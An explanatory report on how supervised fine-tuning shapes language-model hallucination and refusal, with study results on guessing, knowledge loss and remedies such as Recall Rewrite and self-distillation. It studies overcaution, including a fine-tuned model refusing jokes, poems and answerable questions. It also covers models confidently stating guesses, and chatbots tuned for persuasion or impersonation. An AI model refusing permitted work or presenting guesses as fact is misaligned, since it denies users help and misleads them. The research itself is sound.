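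Methods that make a model sound more human also help people who want to deceive. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque acknowledge that others could use HAL for impersonation or manipulation, and that there is no direct way to prevent this. Dawkins and colleagues worry about campaigns that flood social media with posts to make an opinion look popular. Every post might express an opinion that somebody really holds, so fact-checking wouldn't expose the campaign.

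Simulated customers could also help a company make its sales chatbot more persuasive. Chen and colleagues used the simulator TRACER to compare seven assistants, and those with the best answers did not always persuade the most customers to leave their details. They want to explore using the simulator to train assistants. If a company rewarded its chatbot only for sales, the chatbot could become more persuasive without becoming more helpful.

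Telling readers that a machine wrote a text would remove the most basic deception, but may change how much they like it. All the comparisons in the study of authors were blind, so they don't show whether readers would still choose the AI excerpts if they knew which ones they were. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 21 of the expert writers discussed learning that they had preferred AI text. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from a person's, and the writers wanted publishers and online platforms to require disclosure. Readers will have to rely on such rules for text from fine-tuned models like these, because the AI detector Pangram missed 97% of the fine-tuned excerpts.

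## Why copying trainers' answers can produce false statements

A trainer can write a true sentence, and a model that learns from it can produce a similar one that is only a guess. The jobs and children mentioned in BlenderBot's conversations are an obvious example, but this can happen even when the demonstrations contain no false statements.

### Schulman's argument

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it gave three reasons why it was hard to stop the model from producing plausible but wrong answers. First, RL had no source of truth to check answers against. Second, training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Third, SFT misleads a model because the ideal answer "depends on what the model knows", while a demonstration reflects what the trainer knows.

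John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts formed in pretraining, and said that fine-tuning teaches the model to turn those facts into answers. If a demonstration gives "sci-fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, and the model already has that fact, it learns to draw on its stored facts when it answers. But if the trainer names *Solo* as the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the pretraining text didn't mention the film, the model learns to give answers that it has no facts for.

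The problem isn't limited to facts. The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* describes it for any model that imitates people who have information it lacks. If x is the person's answer and h is the missing information, the best the model can do is

P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h)

This is the same as guessing h and then answering as confidently as someone who had looked it up, so nothing in the output shows that the model guessed.

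### A birth year the model can't recall

In an invented example, a user asks when Agnes Thorley, an obscure Scottish botanist who collected mosses in the 1890s, was born. The trainer finds the year in a parish register and writes "1874." The model has no record of Thorley, but it uses the 1890s to narrow the answer to 50 plausible years and assigns each a 2% probability.

Suppose that before training, the model gives a year 40% of the time and otherwise says it isn't sure. The probability of the trainer's answer is then 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, and the loss is 4.83. If training makes the model always give a year, the probability rises to 0.02 and the loss falls to 3.91, although the model is no better at picking the right year.

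Memorizing "1874" would lower the loss further, but would help only with questions about Thorley. Learning to name a year lowers the loss on every demonstration of this kind and can carry over to new questions. If asked about another forgotten botanist, the model would state a year as plainly as the trainer did, and would be right about one time in 50.

What the model learns depends on a fact about the model that the trainer can't see:

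| | Trainer writes the year | Trainer writes "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model can recall the year | Practice in recalling facts | Practice in withholding facts |
| Model can't recall the year | Practice in guessing | Practice in admitting ignorance |

Hiring better-informed trainers doesn't solve this problem, because they will write more answers that the model can't recall. Replacing the trainers with a stronger model doesn't solve it either. Schulman predicted that small models trained on a larger model's answers, such as those in the Alpaca set, would learn to make things up more often.

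Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument but limited it to requests for facts from the model's memory, as opposed to requests to summarize a supplied text or write a story. Goldberg concluded that requests for remembered facts need RL, because made-up answers are usually wrong and will tend to get low scores. Schulman thought that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt or question a premise, and that RL can teach it when to do so. But he acknowledged that human raters often can't check a claim, and that they reward whatever sounds right.

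Some of Goldberg's readers objected that Schulman's explanation assumes the model's store of facts is fixed. SFT usually changes all the weights, so training on the *Solo* example might teach the model about the film.

### Evidence that models copy guessing

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether demonstrations determine what a model does when it can't recall an answer. They gave the base model Llama 2 7B trivia questions, sampled 12 answers to each, and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model on different answers:

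- One copy trained on the correct answer to every question. The less familiar a new question was, the more often this copy gave a wrong answer.
- Another trained on "I don't know" wherever the question was unfamiliar. On new questions, it said "I don't know" more often as they became less familiar.
- A third trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but without matching them to unfamiliar questions. It said "I don't know" about as often for familiar questions as for unfamiliar ones.

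The third copy shows that examples of admitting ignorance aren't enough. They have to match what this particular model doesn't know.

A multiple-choice test gives even clearer evidence of copying. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's answers came to an even split between B and C. A model whose training answers were spread evenly over all four letters also spread its guesses over all four. The letters contain no information about the world, so the model must have learned from the demonstrations how to guess.

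### Learning new facts and losing old ones

Unknown facts in demonstrations can also cause errors in ways other than guessing. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model had to answer the questions from memory.

To find out what the model already knew, the researchers asked it each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the facts into four groups:

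- **Highly known:** the model's most probable answer was always correct.
- **Maybe known:** its most probable answer was sometimes correct.
- **Weakly known:** its most probable answer was never correct, but the correct answer sometimes came up in random samples.
- **Unknown:** it never gave the correct answer.

The groups predicted later performance well. After fine-tuning, models got more than 95% of the highly known facts right. The method also identified unknown facts better than one based on the model's own estimate of whether an answer was true.

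Models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, their tendency to give wrong answers to other questions rose linearly. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models get most of their facts from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use those facts more efficiently.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this experiment to find the cause. They defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their results concern only lost knowledge. Their training set had 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, all simple and taken from Wikipedia, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They left other highly known facts out of training to test whether the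 model could still recall them.

The smallest of their three models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, learned the question-and-answer format within one or two epochs. At that point it got 93% of the held-out facts right. As it then learned the new facts, its accuracy on the held-out ones fell to 78%. The fall stopped when the model had learned nearly all the new facts. When the researchers trained on known facts only, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at about 96%. So the loss came from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning on questions and answers.

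Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended 11 or 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts. All three models lost more of the facts they only partly knew. In the smallest, accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

These results partly support Goldberg's readers. The model learned the new facts and could answer about 95% of the questions it had trained on, but in the process it lost some of the facts it already had.

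Training only on known facts has a drawback too. It lowered accuracy on weakly known facts from about 15–17% to 4–5%, while standard training on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice with easy facts may make it harder for a model to recall facts it has barely learned.

The experiment probably exaggerates what happens to a real chatbot. Half of the training examples contained facts that were new to the model, and the researchers repeated the examples for dozens of epochs. In ordinary chatbot training, most prompts are for something other than an obscure fact, and many developers now stop after two to five epochs.

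### Why similar names cause more forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the lost facts. The model might have copied a general habit of answering without knowing, as Schulman described. It might have run out of room to store facts. Or the new facts might have interfered with old ones that the model represents similarly.

To test these explanations, they taught the model that thousands of invented places were in real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly.

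With a million new facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points. The random identifiers never reduced it by more than 4 points, however many the researchers used. A shortage of room in the model should have caused similar losses with either kind of name. A general habit of guessing should have done the same, because both sets trained the model to answer questions about places it had never encountered.

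Accuracy also fell more when the invented names were more similar to real ones. The researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with random characters, then trained models on 10,000 facts of each kind. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points with the full names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two replaced and 2.1 with random identifiers. The base model's internal representations followed the same order, with those of the full names closest to those of real cities.

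This test doesn't decisively rule out copied guessing. A model can easily distinguish "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city's name, so it could learn to guess about such identifiers without changing its answers about real places. A guessing habit may also carry over more readily between similar questions. But the model had reliably recalled the facts in this test, so a habit of guessing when it can't recall something shouldn't affect them.

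Measurements inside the model also suggest that interference is the cause. Its representations of real places shifted by about 5% in the first epoch with both random identifiers and name-like places. After that, they did not shift further with random identifiers, but the shift grew to about 11% with name-like places.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which each fact links a key (the model's representation of the place) to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan:

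change in score = η × a × overlap(Bergadena, Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, a depends on the answers, and the overlap measures how similar the two keys are. The model gets Milan wrong once the score of "Greece" exceeds the score of "Italy".

New facts about different countries push the scores in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. The typical disturbance is therefore proportional to √(M × r²), where M is the number of new facts and r² is their average squared overlap with the old fact. Quadrupling the number of new facts would double the disturbance, as would doubling the overlap. An old fact is safer if its correct answer scores well above the alternatives, which fits the heavier losses among partly known facts. The theory predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many the model will lose.

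### Two remedies

Kaplan and colleagues tested one remedy for developers who don't need the model to learn new facts, and another for those who do.

If the new facts aren't needed, the developer can freeze part of the model. Language models contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which hold much of their factual knowledge. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts.

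If the new facts are needed, the developer can use self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model limits how far its predictions change. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a frozen copy, and then trained on all the facts with an added penalty:

L = L(SFT) + λ × D(copy ‖ model)

L(SFT) is the ordinary SFT loss. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities on the training examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can still learn that Bergadena is in Greece, but the penalty limits how much its other predictions change.

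| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | Not applicable | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, measured from the 93% peak. The result depends on when the developer saves the copy of the model used for self-distillation. A copy saved before any training slowed learning and gave the worst accuracy on held-out facts, possibly because it hindered the model in learning the question format. Penalties that limited changes to the weights instead of the predictions left held-out accuracy at 83% or lower, and LoRA did about as well as the best of these penalties.

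The evidence on freezing is less consistent. In one appendix, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all the attention layers isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and that only one component of those layers should change. But in their measurements for the smallest model, both approaches work about equally well.

They also tried the remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, which mixes facts with ordinary requests. A language model compared the fine-tuned model's answers to 200 instructions with reference answers. The researchers separately tested the fine-tuned model on 229 facts it had known well before fine-tuning.

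| | Preferred over reference answers | Known facts correct before training | Known facts correct after five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | Not applicable |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 82.1% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 81.7% | 86.0% |

The preference figures for the trained models come from the fourth epoch. Kaplan and colleagues report that the model lost 7.4 points under standard SFT, measured from its peak of 86.9% after three epochs. Compared with its starting point, it lost 2.6 points, or about six questions, which could be chance. So on realistic data, the first few epochs of SFT made known facts easier to recall, and the harm appeared only with further training. The remedies look promising, but the researchers tested them here on one small model, with machine-written examples.

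### Guessing and forgetting are different errors

Kaplan and colleagues present interference as an alternative to copied guessing. The two are competing explanations of why a model loses facts it reliably knew, and the evidence favors interference. But Schulman's argument is mainly about questions whose answers the model never knew, which Kaplan and colleagues exclude from their definition of hallucination. Kang and colleagues tested such questions directly and found that the model handled them the way the demonstrations handled unfamiliar questions.

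The same demonstration could cause both errors. Training on Thorley's birth year could encourage a model to invent a year for another unknown botanist, or to give the wrong birth year for a famous scientist with a similar name. A developer could tell the errors apart by testing the model before and after SFT. If a wrong answer replaces "I'm not sure", the model has started guessing, but if it replaces a correct answer, the model has lost the fact, or at least can no longer retrieve it.

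This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Self-distillation keeps a model's predictions close to its earlier ones, which protects the facts it had already learned. But if the earlier model guessed when it lacked the information, self-distillation won't train the new model to answer "I don't know" instead.

### InstructGPT's results

InstructGPT provides the best-known evidence against the idea that SFT makes models less truthful. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only a supplied text, GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers, compared with 8% after SFT and 21% for the finished InstructGPT. One of Goldberg's readers cited this result as a reason to doubt the whole argument. Another replied that the averages don't show how results differed by model size, and that only the largest SFT model made things up less often than InstructGPT.

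These tasks avoid the problem Schulman described. If the prompt includes a biography that gives Thorley's birth year as 1874, the trainer and the model have the same information. A demonstration that repeats the year teaches the model to use the supplied text, which is right whatever the model remembers. The measure also doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. A correct fact from memory counts as made up if it isn't in the text, and an error copied from the text doesn't count. The low SFT figure is good evidence that trainers taught the model to stay within a text, but it isn't evidence about how accurately the model recalls facts.

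TruthfulQA is closer to a test of recall, because it supplies no source text. Its 817 questions include whether coughing can stop a heart attack. OpenAI's summary figures show no gain from SFT on this test, but the detailed results that Ouyang and colleagues give for the largest models are more mixed. These are the results when the prompt included six sample questions and answers:

| | True | True and informative |
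|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| SFT model | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, from 43.8% for GPT-3 to 85.2%. That reply counts as true because it makes no false claim, and almost all the extra true answers were uninformative. Only 20.6% of the SFT model's answers were both true and informative.

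Trainers' demonstrations can teach a model to guess, but they can also make it better at following an instruction not to guess. However, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a model that avoids those may still make up details such as a person's birth year.

### Errors that begin before fine-tuning

Base models already produce false statements, so SFT can't be the only cause. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on 2025 work with Adam Kalai and two others, Vempala traces the problem to pretraining and to how developers score models afterwards. Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical.

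The pretraining part of the argument applies even if the training text contains no errors. A model learns to produce text like the text it trained on, and some false statements look just like true ones. "Thorley was born in 1874" and "Thorley was born in 1871" are equally plausible to a model that has no record of Thorley. Arize, an AI software company, quotes Vempala's summary of the main theorem, which amounts to

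hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − a correction term

The misclassification rate is how often the model would fail to distinguish true statements from false ones. If it were 10%, the model's hallucination rate would be at least 20% minus the correction.

Lecture notes from MIT (2026) define the hallucination error as the probability that a model's output is an error, and point out that it can be zero, so not every possible model must hallucinate. A program that always replies "I don't know" has zero hallucination error, but it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text, and pretraining rewards predicting it well.

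The other part of the argument is that models are rewarded for guessing after pretraining. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of ten questions would score two points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Vempala proposes giving wrong answers a negative score and "I don't know" a score of zero. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If it loses three points, the model must be more than 75% likely to be right.

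Kang and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning support this part of the theory. They gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess scored 5p − 3 on average, where p is the chance of being right. When "I don't know" also scored −3, guessing was always better, and the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When "I don't know" scored 0, guessing was better only if p was above 60%, and the model declined to answer more often as the questions became less familiar.

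The theory explains why a base model has gaps in its knowledge and why developers' tests may encourage it to guess when it doesn't know. It doesn't measure how many false statements trainers' demonstrations add or prevent. It is compatible with Schulman's argument, because SFT can reward guessing without any test. A trainer who can look everything up has little reason to write "I don't know", and the loss then penalizes the model for saying it. Developers using RL can change the score for admitting ignorance, but with SFT they have to change the demonstrations.

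## Preparing demonstrations so that the model states less that is false

A trainer's answer may contain ten facts of which the model can recall only eight. Training on the other two can teach it to guess, and can also disturb facts it already had. A developer can reduce both risks by editing each answer to fit the model before training:

1. Split the answer into claims that someone could check one at a time.
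2. Ask the base model about each claim several times, in different words, to find out whether it can recall it.
3. Remove the claims it can't recall, and rewrite the rest as a complete answer.
4. If too little remains to answer the request, replace the answer with a statement that the model doesn't know.

This procedure tests whether the model can recall a fact, not whether the fact is true. In one demonstration, an OpenAssistant volunteer had correctly written that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 3 4B, a small base model, for this figure in five ways. All ten of its answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The researchers' software therefore deleted the correct figure and kept the rest of the volunteer's answer.

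Trainers can't do this editing unaided, and the edited answers suit only the model they were tested on.

### Training on the model's own answers

A simpler method is to let the base model write the factual answers, on the assumption that it will mostly use facts it learned in pretraining. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *FLAME* with Llama 2 70B and 3,200 prompts from OpenAssistant. They kept the human answers to prompts that didn't call for facts, such as a request for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. For each factual prompt, they showed the base model five similar prompts with human answers, then had it write ten answers to use as training data.

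They tested the models by having each write biographies of 183 people. Software split the biographies into claims and checked them.

| Llama 2 70B | Average share correct | Correct claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with five sample biographies | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| SFT on human answers | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| SFT on its own answers to factual prompts | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |

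SFT on human answers made the biographies longer, so they contained more correct claims but twice as many false ones. Using the model's own answers instead produced about a quarter fewer false claims and only slightly fewer correct ones. A language model rated the two fine-tuned versions about equally on general requests. Accuracy rose from 38.6% to 41.4% on another set of factual requests but did not improve on a third set.

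Becker and colleagues repeated the method with Qwen 3 4B and found no gain. The biography score was 34.1 after training on human answers and 33.4 after training on the model's own. Training on a base model's answers may reinforce the errors in them, which is probably a bigger problem for a model with 4 billion weights than for one with 70 billion. When the researchers checked the model's answers against Wikipedia and removed unsupported claims before training, the score rose to 39.9.

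### The Recall Rewrite rule

Becker and colleagues' main method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answers and follows the four steps above. They used 3,468 English prompts from OpenAssistant, each with its first reply. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, split the replies into 64,301 claims and labeled 39,853 of them as dependent on stored knowledge. It wrote five questions about each of these, and Qwen answered every question twice. GPT-5 mini then classified each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither.

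The software kept a claim only if it met both conditions:

- At least two of the five questions produced a supporting answer.
- No more than two of the five questions produced a contradicting answer.

One supporting question isn't enough, because a question can reveal its own answer. The rule allows some contradiction because a vague question may have several correct answers.

A badly worded question can still get a fact removed even though the model has it. One claim was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. Nine of Qwen's ten answers gave the right year, but all five questions also asked for the city, and three of them produced an answer that named the wrong city. The claim failed the test because those three questions counted as contradicting it.

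The rule removed 20.6% of the knowledge-dependent claims. GPT-5 mini rewrote the answers without those claims and replaced 302 answers with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information." Most of the other answers changed little, and half of them kept at least 97% of their original length. The whole process cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, but it might cost much more for a million long answers.

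### Fewer false claims, and fewer true ones

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on the original answers and, separately, on the rewritten ones. Each version then wrote biographies of 500 people.

| | Original answers | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Score, counting refusals as fully correct | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| People the model declined to describe | 4 | 252 |
| Share of claims that were supported | 36.0% | 56.2% |
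| Total supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |

Refusals account for much of the rise in accuracy score from 34.1 to 76.4. Each refusal counts as 100, so the 252 refusals contributed 50.4 points to the new score. The biographies the model did write averaged about 52.

The fall in supported claims shows how much correct information users lost. But this count is also misleading on its own, because a model can raise it by writing longer answers, even if they contain more mistakes. The table implies that false claims fell even more, from about 9,000 to 2,000.

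Most of the refusals were reasonable. The model trained on the original answers described 248 of the 252 people, but in 224 of these biographies fewer than 40% of the claims were true. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. Recall Rewrite also made the remaining answers more accurate. For people both models described, the average biography went from 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims to 10.3 true and 8.0 false.

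Recall Rewrite refused more answerable requests on WildHalu, a test that asks about 500 varied subjects. The score rose from 74.4 to 84.1, and refusals rose from 2 to 55. Eight of those refusals concerned subjects that the other model had described mostly correctly. One of these subjects was the blood-thinning drug Lovenox, and all 21 of the other model's claims about it were supported.

An invented test of ten questions shows how the choice of score can change which model looks best:

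| Model | Correct | False | Declined | Accuracy | Score if refusals count as correct | Guessing rate | Correct minus false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 90% | 17% | +3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10% | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| D | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 100% | +6 |

Model A declined nothing, so its score is 50% whether or not refusals count as correct. Model C looks best if refusals count as correct, although it answers only one question. The guessing rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model either declined or answered falsely. Model D guesses whenever it lacks the answer, but it knows so much more than B that it still scores higher when each false answer cancels a correct one. If a false answer did five times as much harm as a correct one did good, B would be the better choice, scoring −1 to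 D's −2.

### Demonstrations of declining to answer

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the facts in the training answers that aren't refusals affect how often a model declines. They trained three versions of Qwen on the same prompts, with the same 302 refusals and with 1,777 ordinary answers that differed only in the share of knowledge-dependent claims Qwen could recall.

| Claims the model could recall | People it declined to describe, of 500 | Share of claims supported | Total supported claims |
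|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The same 302 refusals had almost no effect when the ordinary answers contained many facts the model couldn't recall. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that examples of admitting ignorance work only if they match what the model doesn't know. The effect wasn't gradual, since the versions with 50% and 0% were about equally accurate. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the ordinary answers averaged 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last.

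The number of refusals in the training data matters too. When the researchers kept the usual Recall Rewrite filter but used 100 refusals instead of 302, the model declined to describe 66 people instead of 252, and its score fell from 76.4 to 49.7.

A model can also learn to decline too readily. Half the questions in the RefuNQ test mention something invented. Recall Rewrite raised the share of these that the model refused from 50.7% to 79.1%, but the published figures imply that it also raised refusals of genuine questions from 24% to about 47%. Some of those refusals were probably right, since a small model can't answer every question. Still, the share of correct decisions rose only from 63.3% to 65.9%.

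Some refusals in the training data were clearly mistakes. GPT-5 mini had replaced the answers to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to a logic puzzle about pizza with refusals, though neither needed obscure facts. The fine-tuned model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and similar writing. Trainers could catch such mistakes by reading the 302 refusals, which is far less work than writing thousands of answers.

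Trainers could also replace the stock refusal, which teaches the model to withhold even the facts it can recall, with a partial answer. If the model can recall that Agnes Thorley, an invented botanist, collected mosses in Scotland but can't recall her year of birth, a good demonstration would give the first fact and say that the year is unknown.

### Demonstrations that use sources

Another solution is to give the model the information it lacks. To train OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), people answered questions using a text-based web browser and collected quotations to support their answers. The model learned to imitate them. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with quotations from web pages and could decline to answer.

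The source has to be available when the model answers, not just when someone writes the demonstration. Lin and colleagues showed this in a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B. Its biographies were 39.1% accurate when it wrote from memory and 55.4% accurate when software added relevant text to the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the more accurate biographies, leaving the added text out of the prompts. Its accuracy from memory fell to 35.7%, lower than the 37.9% it reached after training on biographies it had written from memory. The more accurate biographies contained more facts that the model couldn't recall, so training on them taught it to guess.

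Demonstrations with sources must also be faithful to them. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thulke and colleagues, who removed training answers that departed from the supplied text. The resulting model was more faithful to its sources. Such a model can still quote a web page that is wrong, but a citation lets the reader check the claim.

### Softening the training target

A developer can also leave a doubtful claim in the demonstration but train the model to be less certain of it. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, used software to mark the words that state facts and to rate how poorly supported each sentence was. A sentence that depends on a doubtful earlier one receives at least the same risk rating. Training then adds a penalty to the usual loss:

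L = L(SFT) + λ × average of α × [−log(1 − p)]

Here p is the probability the model gives to the demonstration's token, α is higher for riskier claims, and λ sets the overall strength. For a given α, the penalty is about 3.3 times as large when p is 0.9 as when p is 0.5, so it mainly discourages near-certainty.

Compared with ordinary SFT, PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests by 0.5, 1.4 and 2.8 points in three models. These gains are small, and they provide little evidence about human demonstrations or recall, because DeepSeek-V3, another language model, wrote the training answers and the tests supplied reference documents. PRISM applies the penalty only where the demonstration's token would remain the model's first choice. Software that always picks the most probable token could therefore still produce the doubtful claim on a training prompt, with no warning to the reader.

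### Training on factuality scores

Preference training can discourage false claims directly. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had a model write several answers to each prompt, scored them for accuracy, and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. One scoring method checked the claims against Wikipedia. The other turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and measured confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The second method needs no reference text, but it can reward a misconception that the model repeats consistently.

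This training reduced the rate of factual errors by 58% in biographies and 40% in answers to medical questions, compared with Meta's chatbot version of Llama 2 7B. Automatic scoring also saves a lot of work, since professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography.

Rewarding a chatbot only for accuracy or only for helpfulness can worsen the other quality. In FLAME, Lin and colleagues found that ordinary preference training after SFT on human answers lowered biography accuracy from 44.7% to 42.3%. When they instead used the model's own answers to factual prompts in SFT and then rewarded both qualities, accuracy was 47.9%, and a judge rated the model about as helpful as the one given ordinary training.

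Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with the versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B that its developers released after each training stage.

| OLMo 3 7B | Score, counting refusals as correct | People it declined to describe, of 500 | Share of claims supported | Total supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 34.7 | 9 | 30.7% | 4,638 |
| After preference training | 66.3 | 200 | 45.7% | 5,230 |
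| After RL | 72.4 | 229 | 51.8% | 4,860 |
| Recall Rewrite, SFT only | 56.6 | 120 | 47.3% | 3,730 |

The later stages taught the model to decline to write some biographies, but the total number of supported claims didn't fall because the biographies it did write contained more of them. On WildHalu, however, Recall Rewrite scored 82.5, while the model after RL scored 78.4. The comparison is rough, since OLMo's developers used different training data. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether Recall Rewrite would still help a model that then went through preference training and RL.

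### How often current chatbots guess

The best current evidence on guessing comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its index subtracts false answers from correct ones and does not penalize declining to answer. This is how the last column of the ten-question example is scored, but the index uses a scale from −100 to 100. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without search or other tools.

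The results vary widely. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the guessing rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The published rates and index scores imply roughly these results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | False | Declined | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 54 |
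| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers of the three, but it also gave more than three times as many false answers as Carbon. Argon was the least likely to mislead, but it declined to answer about half the questions.

Newer models don't always guess less. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. All three models in the table give far more correct answers than false ones, but Artificial Analysis (2026) has replaced some of the questions since the launch, so the results aren't directly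 comparable.

These are tests of complete products, so they don't show whether SFT caused Argon's low guessing rate or GPT-6.2 Astra's high one.

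## Teaching reasoning by demonstration

A model can recall every fact it needs and still get a question wrong if the answer takes several steps to work out. For these questions, a demonstration is a worked solution. Trainers usually write it after they have solved the problem, so it shows the steps that worked but little of how the trainers found them.

### What a worked solution leaves out

Suppose a user asks what an $80 coat costs after a shop raises the price by 25% and then takes 25% off. A trainer answers: "The rise adds $20, so the coat costs $100. The sale takes off 25% of $100, which is $25. The coat now costs $75."

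A model might write this instead: "The rise adds $20, so the coat costs $100. The sale then takes off 25%, which is $20. The coat is back to its original price of $80." The second sentence is wrong because $20 is 25% of the old price, not the new one. The answer reads as smoothly as the trainer's, and a rater who trusts a confident tone could easily accept it.

The trainer may have made the same mistake at first, wondered whether the two changes really cancel out, and gone back. A model that trains on the finished solution gets no practice in questioning a step and going back to it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, calls this a weakness of SFT, because people's answers often leave out reflection and checking. According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), people's solutions may also be terse or unlike the model's own reasoning, and training on such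 solutions can lead to superficial imitation or memorization.

The loss adds to the problem. The trainer's solution is about 35 tokens long, and only one of them, the "25" in "$25", shows whether the model takes the percentage of the right price. Suppose two models assign these probabilities to the trainer's tokens:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The "25" in "$25" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 tokens that another writer might phrase differently | 0.9 | 0.5 |
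| The other 24 tokens | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean loss | 0.17 | 0.27 |

Model A has a lower loss than Model B, even though Model A will usually get the price wrong and Model B gets the sum right in words that differ from the trainer's. Model A's mistake adds little to its loss because, during training, the model is given the trainer's "$25" before it predicts the final price. In use, the error carries through to the final price.

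### School mathematics in 2021

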